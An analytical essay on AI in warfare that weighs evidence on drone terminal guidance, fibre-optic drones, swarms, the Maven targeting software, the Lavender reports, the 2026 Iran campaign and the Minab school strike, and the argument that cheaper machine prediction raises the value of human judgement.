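The module is worth buying even if the famous claim about it is badly exaggerated. It adds 30 per cent to the price of the drone, so it pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by the same proportion, from 15 to 19.5 per cent for an average pilot or from 40 to 52 per cent for a skilled one. This may be why armies have bought the technology without waiting for a proper trial.

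Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought that year, about a million, and that the guidance would make each one three or four times as likely to hit. If half of a fleet becomes three or four times as accurate and the other half stays the same, the fleet scores 2 to 2.5 times as many hits, so the article's estimate of a twelvefold increase in killing power is much too high.

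Bad weather and decoys reduce the gain. If fog prevented a lock on a quarter of flights, and pilots steering those by hand hit 15 per cent of the time, the average hit rate would drop from 75 to 60 per cent, or 1.7 drones per hit. If 40 per cent of the targets pilots chose were decoys, the hit rate for real targets would be 36 per cent, or 2.8 drones per real hit. Unaided pilots who fell for the same decoys would need 11 drones per real hit.

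This comparison holds only while a person picks the target. When software picks it, the result depends on whether the software is easier to fool than a pilot, and CSIS is inconsistent about this. It says in its summary that AI helps counter decoys that deceive the human eye, but in a later chapter it describes inflatable tanks and false guns that confuse both algorithms and operators. It also reports trouble with fast or camouflaged targets and sensors that malfunction in harsh weather. Even with a good lock, the drone usually just hits somewhere on the vehicle. A tank may survive that, whereas a pilot with a working link can aim for the thin armour.

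### A cable instead of a computer

Both armies also get around jamming with fibre-optic drones, which unroll a cable thinner than fishing line as they fly. Commands and video travel through the cable, so there is no radio signal to jam. The pilot has a clear picture and stays in control until impact, and can break off the attack.

Russia first used these drones on a large scale in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into its Kursk region. The Ukrainians depended on a single supply road, which Russian pilots could watch constantly. Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk and withdrew in March 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* counts the drones among the causes. But a single exposed road was an unusually good place to use them, and other Russian forces were attacking at the same time.

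Ukraine then copied the idea. Its defence ministry received 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025 and, by April 2026, a further delivery total equal to more than 92 per cent of that number, according to *Defense Ministry updates procurement mechanism for fiber-optic drones*. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that these drones had grown from about a fifth to 70 per cent of the drones in use in Ukraine's National Guard. Militaries therefore had a way to resist jamming other than autonomy.

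Good fibre-optic cable has risen from about $4 to nearly $30 per kilometre, according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, which cites the Financial Times. At the old price, 30 km cost $120, less than Makarchuk's guidance module. It now costs nearly $1,000, nearly twice as much as the $500 drone in the table. Some manufacturers have gone back to wireless control or fitted Starlink satellite terminals at about $300, which also keep a person in control. Most of the fibre comes from China, and Russia gets better terms because it buys centrally and in bulk.

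At current prices, the guidance module is therefore cheaper than the cable over long distances, although both cost little compared with a truck or a tank. The cable also saves no labour, because someone still has to fly the drone for the whole trip.

### How many drones one person can control

Researchers who study human control of robots estimate the number of vehicles one operator can handle, the fan-out, with a simple formula:

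fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it before turning to the next one. A pilot who steers an FPV drone by hand must attend to it constantly, so its neglect time is zero and the pilot can control only one drone, a fan-out of one.

Automatic tracking in the last 12 seconds of a flight barely increases the number of drones one pilot can fly at once. On a ten-minute flight, the pilot is still busy for 9 minutes and 48 seconds, so the number rises only to 1.02. The gain comes from better accuracy. A pilot who makes two flights an hour gets 0.3 hits an hour if 15 per cent of flights hit their target, and 1.5 if 75 per cent do. Training also gets shorter. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate self-guided drones in between 30 minutes and a day.

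To control more drones at once, a pilot has to leave the flight out and the search to software. If a drone flies itself for eight minutes and needs two minutes of attention near the target, the fan-out, or number of drones one person can control, is 8/2 + 1 = 5. Serhiy Kupriienko, head of the Ukrainian company Swarmer, says human pilots struggle with more than five, though he sells software meant to remove that limit. If the person only approves each strike, and this takes 30 seconds of a ten-minute flight, the formula gives 20 drones.

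The formula assumes that the drones need attention one after another, but in an attack they tend to arrive together. If five reach the target area at once and each needs two minutes of the operator's attention, the last one circles for eight minutes while its battery drains and its target drives away. Adding an average wait of two minutes to each interaction cuts the fan-out from 5 to 3. An attacker can stagger the launches but loses the surprise of a simultaneous strike.

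*Defining Autonomy* reports that sending one FPV drone against one target takes three to six people, including the pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosives and a commander who approves the strike. If a team of four operated five drones instead of one, it would have 1.25 drones per person instead of 0.25, but someone would have to prepare five times as many explosive charges.

Moving soldiers out of danger is easier than reducing the number needed. In December 2024 Ukrainian troops attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People controlled every machine remotely, so the operation may have taken as many soldiers as an ordinary assault, or more, but none of them was in the line of fire. Severini argues that even inferior robots are worth using for a country as short of people as Ukraine, and this argument does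 not depend on the robots being autonomous.

### When numbers beat quality

Advocates of cheap drones in large numbers often rely on a model by Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who wrote during the First World War. Two forces, *A* and *B*, shoot at each other. Each unit of *A* destroys enemy units at a rate α, and each unit of *B* at a rate β. The losses are then

d*A*/d*t* = −β*B* and d*B*/d*t* = −α*A*

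Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

α(*A*₀² − *A*²) = β(*B*₀² − *B*²)

where *A*₀ and *B*₀ are the starting numbers. In a fight to the finish, *A* wins if α*A*₀² is greater than β*B*₀². Quality counts once and numbers count squared, so a force half as large needs units four times as good just to draw. If the units are equally good, 100 of them will wipe out 50 and have about 87 left.

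This square law holds only if every unit can reach every enemy, if units switch to a new target as soon as they destroy the old one, and if neither side receives reinforcements, hides or runs away. When units meet one at a time, or fire blindly into an area, numbers and quality count equally.

Most attack drones do not fit the model, because they blow up on impact and so behave like ammunition. A thousand drones with a 15 per cent hit rate score 150 hits, and doubling either the number of drones or the hit rate gives 300. The units in the model are also interchangeable, but a drone cannot hold a village. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general cited by Military Times, argues that drones have complemented infantry, tanks and artillery in Ukraine without replacing them.

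Adding weapons has a bigger effect when the defence can stop only a limited number at once. If it can shoot down 20 drones, an attack by 25 gets 5 through and an attack by 50 gets 30 through, so doubling the attack gets six times as many through. Russia's long-range campaign relies partly on this effect. Its Shahed drones cost about $35,000 each and hit their targets less than 10 per cent of the time, which makes at least $350,000 per hit, yet CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* rates them the most cost-effective munition in Russia's strike arsenal. Drones used in this way have to be cheap to produce, but they don't need to make decisions on board.

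Coordination is valuable when drones have to divide targets among themselves. If ten perfectly accurate drones each choose at random among ten trucks, they will hit about 6.5 trucks on average, because some will choose the same truck. If they divide the trucks among themselves, they will hit all ten.

### Swarms, counted by what the software coordinates

A swarm in the strict sense is a group of vehicles that exchange information and divide the work without a person directing each one. The machines at Lyptsi were not a swarm by this standard, because people did all of the coordinating.

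The largest groups of vehicles have been operated in trials without an enemy. In October 2016 the Pentagon released 103 small Perdix drones from three fighter jets over California, and they flew in formation and adjusted to each other. In a later DARPA programme, the American company Raytheon reported that one operator had controlled 130 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones. These trials show that software can keep more than 100 vehicles organised, but nobody was jamming their links or shooting at them, and the Perdix drones carried no weapons.

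Ukraine has used only small drone swarms in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units using Swarmer's software usually sent out three drones together and sometimes as many as eight. A person approves each strike in Swarmer's system. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that some long-range attacks involved about 20 drones, with some distracting or destroying air defences while others headed for the target. People supervised the software that spotted threats and planned routes, and the official did not say how much of the coordination between drones was automated. CSIS found that swarming in Ukraine was still limited to small experiments.

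Drones in a swarm have to communicate to coordinate, usually by radio, so swarming brings back part of the vulnerability to jamming that onboard tracking removes. If the links between the drones fail, each can still attack, but they can no longer divide the targets among themselves.

### How quickly the other side adapts

Russia's lead in fibre-optic drones lasted about a year. By mid-2025 Ukrainian companies were catching up, and within months the military had approved more than 80 designs. One Ukrainian unit now has a model that reaches about 40 km. According to Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, Russia introduced drones with 50 km of cable in late 2025. Hezbollah has since used fibre-optic drones against Israeli troops in Lebanon. CSIS argues that an advantage in guidance software should last longer, because an opponent can copy hardware within weeks but struggles to extract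 encrypted code. However, Russian engineers can write their own tracking software.

Defenders have moved from blocking a drone's signal to destroying the drone, which works whether a pilot, a cable or a computer is guiding it. RBC-Ukraine reported in 2026 that Ukrainian interceptor drones increasingly steer themselves into Russian Shaheds once an operator has locked on. Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that Ukraine has reached that rate against Russia's faster jet-powered drones, and that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on making more of them. At a 55 per cent kill rate, Russia has to launch about 2.2 jet drones for each one that gets through, and more for each one that hits its target.

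Ukraine has also given more than ten units an automated gun turret to shoot down fibre-optic drones. Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym* describes how the turret detects and tracks an incoming drone and calculates its path, and a soldier then presses a button to authorise the shot. The turret handles the steps that are too fast for a person, but the Ukrainians have judged that there is still time for a soldier to decide whether to fire.

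## Automated planning and target selection

An officer who approves a strike from a headquarters usually sees only a file about the target, whereas a soldier at a turret can see the drone he is about to shoot down. Other people, and increasingly software, compile this file. Staffs have traditionally needed hours or days to prepare such files and the plans based on them, and automation is meant to shorten that time.

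### From sensor data to a plan

The best-documented headquarters software is Maven Smart System, built mainly by the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reconstructs how it works from official demonstrations, company documents and interviews.

Suppose again that a mobile rocket launcher drives out of a wood. The software first combines data from many sensors on one map. In 2024 the version at CENTCOM, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Image-recognition models then search the video and satellite pictures, and one of them draws a yellow box around the launcher. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. If he confirms it, the launcher becomes a nominated target, with coordinates and a priority. The software then ranks the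 aircraft and missiles that could attack it, based on time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer picks one and sends the request up the chain of command. After the strike, analysts use the same screen to assess the damage.

Maven's newest part is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text. Analysts can question it in plain English, ask it to find patterns in thousands of detections, and have it draft alternative plans, which the military calls courses of action. The model has been Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. In 2026 the Pentagon decided to replace it after Anthropic refused to lift its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

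Automation saves the most time on searching through data and copying it between systems. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has described staff moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data. Taken literally, this means that an analyst who no longer had to gather data could do 33 times as much analysis, but Cukor was speaking loosely and about his own project.

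People still have to decide whether an object marked by the software is a launcher, who is near it, whether the law allows the strike and whether destroying it would help. In American operations, lawyers review each nominated target and a three-star commander usually approves it, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. People also have to keep old entries on the target list up to date. All this work grows in proportion to the number of targets the software finds.

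Software can detect a vehicle without identifying who is inside. In 2019, Maven picked out a vehicle at Barisha, close to where American troops were raiding the compound of the leader of Islamic State. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) retells a survivor's account, first given to the American broadcaster NPR, that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the people who acted on the detection were wrong about who was inside.

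### What the exercises measured

In 2020, the US Army began a series of experiments called Project Convergence at Yuma, Arizona. One program searched satellite images for targets and another recommended a weapon for each. Army Futures Command, which ran the experiments, reported that the time from detecting a target to engaging it fell from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, an often-repeated figure.

A howitzer shell takes about a minute to fly 20 km, so for long-range artillery the 20 seconds can cover only the steps up to the order to fire. The 20 minutes appears to describe the Army's ordinary practice, not a comparison test at Yuma against the same targets without the software. The 20-second figure is good evidence that computers can pass data between sensors and guns very quickly. It is much weaker evidence of how the Army would perform against an enemy who hides, and it comes from the organisation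 whose project was being tested.

The claim about staff numbers comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that deploys at short notice. It developed its version of Maven in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Probasco (2024) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people had matched the performance of an American cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS repeats the comparison and calls it the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity.

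Probasco studied how the Army built the software and did not set out to evaluate it. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended one development exercise in June 2023. She does not give times, error rates or the number of targets for either cell, so it is unclear what "performance" means. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, against an enemy trying to survive. The Army also gained better satellites and networks over the next 20 years. The count of 20 people excludes the developers, who came from at least 21 companies and could repair the software when, for example, soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate.

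Even if a fair count came to only 200 people, the cell would still have done the work with a tenth of the staff. The corps's leaders hope to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, without breaks or second opinions, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

The US Air Force has come closer to a proper comparison with its 2025 Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, in which software and human staff both wrote plans for battle problems. DASH-2 ran for two weeks that summer in Las Vegas. According to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*, the Air Force's battle-management team led it, together with a research wing that studies human performance, a training squadron and another Air Force command.

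The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the human teams, with about the same accuracy. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to some 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If accuracy stays the same, 30 times as many options will include 30 times as many bad ones. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid. At that rate, 90 of the 300 solutions to each problem would be invalid, and an officer would need 50 minutes to read all 300 at ten seconds each.

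A two-star general told Breaking Defense that the software had worked about 400 times faster than human staff, but that some of its plans would have failed. He said people would therefore have to check its plans for the foreseeable future. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the Air Force's more enthusiastic press release from a few days earlier.

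Earlier Air Force tests had found subtle errors in machine-made plans, but the DASH-3 experiment had better results. Human staff took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48 per cent of these were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best program reached 97 per cent, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The director of the team behind the experiment told Breaking Defense (2026) that his staff saw no hallucinations (plausible but invented output).

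The comparison favours the software because it sets the best program against typical people. The announcement also describes the software as "up to 90% faster", which would mean nearly two minutes rather than under one, so the two figures may refer to different tasks. The scores are judgements about the plans and do not show that the plans would have beaten an opponent.

Checking would also remove much of the software's speed advantage. If the DASH-3 times refer to a single plan, human staff need about 40 minutes for each workable plan (19 ÷ 0.48) and the best software needs about one, roughly a 38-fold gain. If an officer then spends ten minutes checking every plan, the times rise to about 60 and 11 minutes. The gain falls to about fivefold, which is still a real advantage with human checking in place.

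### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known wartime account of automated target selection is the journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system for selecting people as targets. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published it in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war told Abraham how the army used Lavender.

By their account, the system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad from surveillance data, then gave other residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they matched. Being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise the score. The army set the score above which a person became a potential target, and lowering it produced more targets. In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people.

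Officers had checked a sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. After that, the sources said, they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to make sure the target was a man. Commanders also decided, for reasons unrelated to the software's accuracy, to accept the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant.

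The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides agree that a system exists and helps analysts, but they disagree about how much the analysts contributed. The six officers had direct experience, but they are few and anonymous, and outsiders cannot access the records that could resolve the disagreement.

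The reported figures make it possible to work out how much time careful review takes. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets a day and 10 per cent of them, or 100, are mistakes. The table compares a 20-second review with a ten-minute one, using invented figures for the share of errors each catches.

| | 20 seconds each | 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours per day | 5.6 | 167 |
| Reviewers on eight-hour shifts | 1 | 21 |
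| Share of errors caught (assumed) | 10% | 80% |
| Wrong targets still approved | 90 | 20 |

The careful review takes 30 times as much labour, but this amounts to only 21 people. If Maven lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, a headquarters could double that small cell, review every nomination for ten minutes and still use about 98 per cent fewer staff. On these assumptions, the additional 161 hours prevent 70 wrong strikes. That is one for every 2.3 hours of work, which costs far less than a single cruise missile.

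If enough people work in parallel, review delays each strike by ten minutes. That delay matters more for a mobile launcher than for a bridge. A man whom the army intends to bomb at home, as Abraham's sources described, falls between the two, because he may leave but will probably come back.

Careful reviewers will also reject some sound targets, but this matters little when software nominates more targets than the force can attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that another Israeli system had produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, whereas analysts used to produce 50 a year. The military attacked about half of the system's targets. With twice as many targets as strikes, a commander can discard every doubtful one without reducing the number of strikes.

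The assumed 80 per cent is the weak point of this calculation. A reviewer who sees only the data the software used may learn no more in ten minutes than in 20 seconds, and experiments on overtrust give further reason to doubt the figure. Extra time helps most when the reviewer can consult an independent source, such as a recent photograph.

### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that the Maven software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it existed. American forces had struck 5,500 targets by 11 March. Israel reported more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets.

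People familiar with the operation told the Washington Post that Maven had suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates, and that both countries' militaries used it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said AI tools had cut the time for some work from hours or days to seconds. He added that people would always make the final decision to shoot.

It is hard to say how much of the tenfold increase came from the software. The number of strikes also depends on the supply of aircraft and missiles, and the two countries had spent thousands of hours building target lists before the war. After the first day, the American rate fell to about 400 targets a day (4,500 over the next 11 days). The opening attack may have used up a list that people had prepared over years, leaving new targets to be found and processed more slowly with the software's help. The rate could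 also have fallen because crews were tired or the best targets were gone.

Maven probably made the campaign faster, but this evidence does not show by how much. The strongest claims come from Palantir, anonymous users and officials responsible for the programme. One official at the agency that supplied Maven's image models told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had increased targeting speed tenfold and language models had added a fivefold increase. No published trial supports either number. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had not set and tracked concrete goals for its wider effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The Pentagon has nevertheless asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in its 2027 budget.

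### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Many commentators blamed AI almost immediately.

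The main facts are fairly well established. At least one American missile hit the school, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and a preliminary military inquiry found the United States at fault. The building was on an American target list. It had once belonged to a naval base next door, but satellite images show a wall between the two from 2015, separate entrances to the school by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. The targeting data were out of date, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using them was a failure to take all feasible precautions.

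One anonymous source told the Washington Post that the list identified the school as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites anonymous CNN sources who said that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the target databases that the intelligence was badly out of date, because they were in a hurry to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform.

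AI's role remains in dispute. According to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026), former military officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor that AI was not to blame and that people had missed clear signs of a school. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found three contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* notes that Claude does not create targets directly. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the site had probably been on a list for years, since the United States had planned for war with Iran for decades.

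These accounts could all be true. An old entry could have passed through Maven, and busy staff could have assumed that someone had checked it because it appeared in a modern system. That would be both human error and overreliance on AI. But this is conjecture, as is the suggestion that an algorithm misidentified an image of a school as a military building. As of October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its report.

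If CNN's sources are right, the databases contained a working safeguard and people overrode it. Officials expect analysts to compare old entries with recent satellite images, but three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the speed and scale of the campaign may have kept older targets from getting that check. One of them thought the volume of data could have overwhelmed the analysts. A stricter program that blocked any target with old imagery until an analyst rechecked it would have given the school a better chance of being spared than the commanders did. Removing human approval without adding such a rule would not have helped.

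Rushing also gained very little against a building, and planners had about ten years to notice the wall. The best argument for rushing is that an opening attack should hit every target at once, before the enemy can react, so all the targets have to be ready on the same day. But checking 1,000 targets for an hour each takes 1,000 staff hours, or a working week for 25 analysts. An army that had spent thousands of hours on its target lists could have made those checks, or left the unchecked sites for the second day.

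### More strikes and campaign results

The number of targets struck measures effort. To judge whether a campaign is succeeding, a force has to assess what the enemy can no longer do, which takes longer than counting strikes.

Some people familiar with Maven's use told the Washington Post that it had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. Even so, an Army investigation described Iran's attacks on American bases in the first hours as the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. American and allied forces intercepted most of the incoming weapons, but on 1 March an undetected drone killed six soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. The public record doesn't show whether the attacks would have been worse without the first day's 1,000 strikes on Iran.

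Nine months later, the campaign had not ended the confrontation. Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026) reported that in early December 2026 Iran claimed tankers were still hitting mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and that its Houthi allies were firing missiles at Saudi Arabia. President Trump credited American success mainly to a naval blockade, which is one of the oldest tools of naval war and needs very little rapid target selection. By CENTCOM's count, the blockade had turned back 163 commercial ships.

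The war in Gaza also shows that a force can multiply its strikes without getting proportionate results. Israel had more targets than it could attack, and it killed many Hamas commanders, but Hamas still controlled part of the territory when a ceasefire began in October 2025. Its leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, died in October 2024 after Israeli ground troops came across him by chance. Neither war is a clean test, since political aims and the enemy's resilience mattered more than the speed of any headquarters.

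Striking more targets brings diminishing returns, partly because good planners hit the most valuable targets first. Suppose that each hundred targets is worth 20 per cent less than the hundred before. The first 1,000 strikes then deliver 89 per cent of the total possible value, and the next 1,000 add only 10 percentage points. If one strike in ten is a mistake, the second 1,000 add as many mistakes as the first. Faster target selection is worth most when important targets, such as missile launchers during an invasion, appear briefly and in large numbers, and least when the force is working through a list of buildings.

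The evidence also does not show that better software by itself makes bombing more careful. Shabibi, who analysed the Somali strike figures given earlier, concluded in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there was no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

The last step in the targeting cycle could answer such questions, but it has weakened. American analysts assess a major strike in three phases, and in the third they review all the intelligence to judge how the strike affected the wider mission. After the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, such a review contradicted the president's claim that the programme had been "obliterated", and the defence secretary later fired the head of the agency that produced it. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered the third phase for Minab by early July 2026. A US official replied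 that a separate investigation had taken its place. Commanders went on choosing targets in Iran while only a handful of officers could read what the people involved in the Minab strike had told investigators.

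## Why human judgement may gain value as machines improve

The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings before the Minab strike were deciding how much risk to accept. That is a separate task from finding targets, and it may become more important as software gets better at finding them. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) and developed it in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022).

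They divide every decision into four parts. Data are facts about the situation. Prediction means using those facts to fill in missing information, so it includes recognising a launcher in a photograph as well as forecasting where it will go next. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. Action means carrying out the choice. These parts match Boyd's four steps, with prediction in place of "orient" and judgement in place of "decide".

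Recent AI, in their view, makes only prediction easier. When the price of one good falls, people want more of whatever they use with it. If bread gets cheaper, for example, they also buy more butter. Easier prediction likewise raises the value of data and judgement. A headquarters that used to identify ten possible targets a day and now identifies 1,000 needs accurate records on all of them and someone to decide which are worth attacking. Earlier inventions also shifted human work rather than eliminating it. Engines and long-range weapons automated action, and digital sensors automated data collection, but armies then needed larger headquarters to make sense of it all. Kahn also expects AI to leave people more time for higher-level choices, though only "in a perfect world".

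Good data and clear judgement are both scarce in war. The enemy hides, lies and may tamper with the data, while allies, politicians and officers disagree about what they are fighting for. The enemy can also make both problems worse on purpose. If software is good at finding tanks in fields, the enemy can move its tanks next to a school, and the hard question becomes whether to attack them. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that armies with more AI will depend more on their people.

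In the economics behind this argument, prediction and judgement reinforce each other only as long as judgement is not too difficult. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) reaches this result by modelling a person who chooses between a safe action and a risky one. Someone who cannot work out what the risky action is worth will choose the safe one whatever the machine predicts, so better predictions do not help them. If judgement in war is as hard as Goldfarb and Lindsay believe, some headquarters may gain little from excellent software.

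### Four kinds of military task

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by the quality of the data and by how hard it is to decide on the aim, and they do not claim that every task needs more human judgement.

| | Plenty of good data | Sparse or unreliable data |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim is clear** | Machines do better: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: mistaken targeting |
| **Aim is hard to settle** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People do better: strategy and command |

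Ordering spare parts for trucks belongs in the first box because an army has years of repair records and everyone wants the trucks to run. A 2022 news release from Georgia Tech, where Lindsay teaches, gives a similar civilian example, the mining company Rio Tinto's self-driving trucks, which have good maps and predictable routes.

A weapon that searches for tanks behind enemy lines has a clear goal, but its training images may include few burnt-out tanks under snow, so it may attack a wreck or a tractor. Intelligence analysts have more images than they can look at, yet a change in the war's aims can make much of that data irrelevant, and someone has to notice when that happens. A government deciding whether to open a second front has few comparable cases and no agreed measure of success.

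A task can move to a different box even if the machine stays the same. When the US Army used Patriot in the crowded airspace over Iraq in 2003, the aim was as clear as in the missile attacks it was designed to counter, but the data were much worse.

### How sure is sure enough

Agrawal and colleagues explain judgement with the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Software estimates the chance of fraud. If the bank is certain whether the payment is fraudulent, it knows what to do. Otherwise, it also needs judgement, which means working out how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer and how much by paying a thief.

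The same reasoning gives a rule for a strike. Let *p* be the probability that the target is what it seems to be, *B* the benefit of a correct strike and *C* the cost of a wrong one. A strike is worth more than holding fire when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a wrong strike does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold for attacking is 0.5. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 0.9. An officer whose software estimates an 80 per cent chance that a lorry is a launcher should therefore attack in the first case and hold fire in the second. The software can estimate that probability, *p*, but someone has to set the benefit of a correct strike, *B*, and the harm of a wrong one, *C*.

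The formula assumes that holding fire does no harm. If a real launcher that survives will do damage *L*, the threshold falls to *C* / (*B* + *L* + *C*). With *C* at nine times *B* and *L* at ten times *B*, the threshold is 0.45 instead of 0.9. This is why a ship's crew may reasonably fire on weak evidence when a missile could sink them. The law of war also forbids some attacks, however high *p* is and whatever the benefit.

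All of these values change during a war. Suppose a wrong strike does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, so the threshold is 0.8. Then a mistaken strike kills a family, and an ally threatens to close its airfields if it happens again. The harm from another wrong strike is now 19 times the benefit of a correct one, which raises the threshold to 0.95. The pictures of the next target contain no information about the ally's threat, so the software will keep using 0.8 until someone changes it.

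The officers who described Israel's Lavender system said it was right about 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, acting on its output makes sense only if the harm of killing the wrong person is less than nine times the benefit of killing the right one, before counting bystanders. Commanders made that judgement, whether or not they put it in numbers. In a March 2026 Georgia Tech essay, *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran*, Lindsay likewise argues that loose Israeli rules of engagement probably mattered more to the civilian death toll than automation bias did.

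Human judgement about the harm of a wrong strike matters most when machine predictions are good but not excellent, so better prediction can make that judgement more valuable. Suppose a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, but a careless officer weighs the two equally. If poor sensors give every object a 0.3 probability of being a valid target, his error is harmless because he holds fire either way. If better software gives an object a probability of 0.7, he attacks when he should not, and each attack does average net harm equal to twice the benefit of a correct strike (0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2). At 0.99, he is right to attack despite his error.

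An advocate of automation could accept Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument for current software and still expect it to weaken as prediction improves. Their best answer is that the enemy will keep predictions from becoming nearly certain. Suppose software learned from images in which half of the tank-like objects were real tanks, and it gives an object a 0.9 probability of being a real tank. If the enemy puts out so many decoys that only one tank-like object in ten is real, the true probability is 0.5, even if each decoy is no more convincing than the false tanks in the training images. Even a perfect identification does not settle whether the attacker should destroy the target. A planner may be certain that a target is an enemy runway and still want to spare it for later use.

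Better prediction can lead to more mistakes. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that it allows riskier decisions and could make outcomes more variable. A commander who requires a 0.9 probability that a target is correct refuses 100 strikes in a crowded town when the software puts each at 0.85. An upgrade raises each to 0.95, so he approves them all, and about five hit the wrong target. By his own valuation he is better off, but if he underestimates the harm of a mistake, the upgrade gives him more chances to act on that misjudgement.

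### Why machines do best in orderly institutions

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) argues that the good data and settled aims that automation needs come from institutions. Companies can automate route-finding and billing because they have shared standards, contracts and courts, and because customers behave in fairly regular ways. War breaks down much of this order.

Lindsay considers whether war meets eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed for tasks that suit machine learning, including large sets of past examples, clear feedback, and a pattern that does not change quickly. Only one, a tolerance for error, seems easy to meet in war, though hostage rescues and nuclear operations do not meet it. If AI speeds up war as its supporters expect, the patterns will change faster, and the software will have more trouble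 keeping up.

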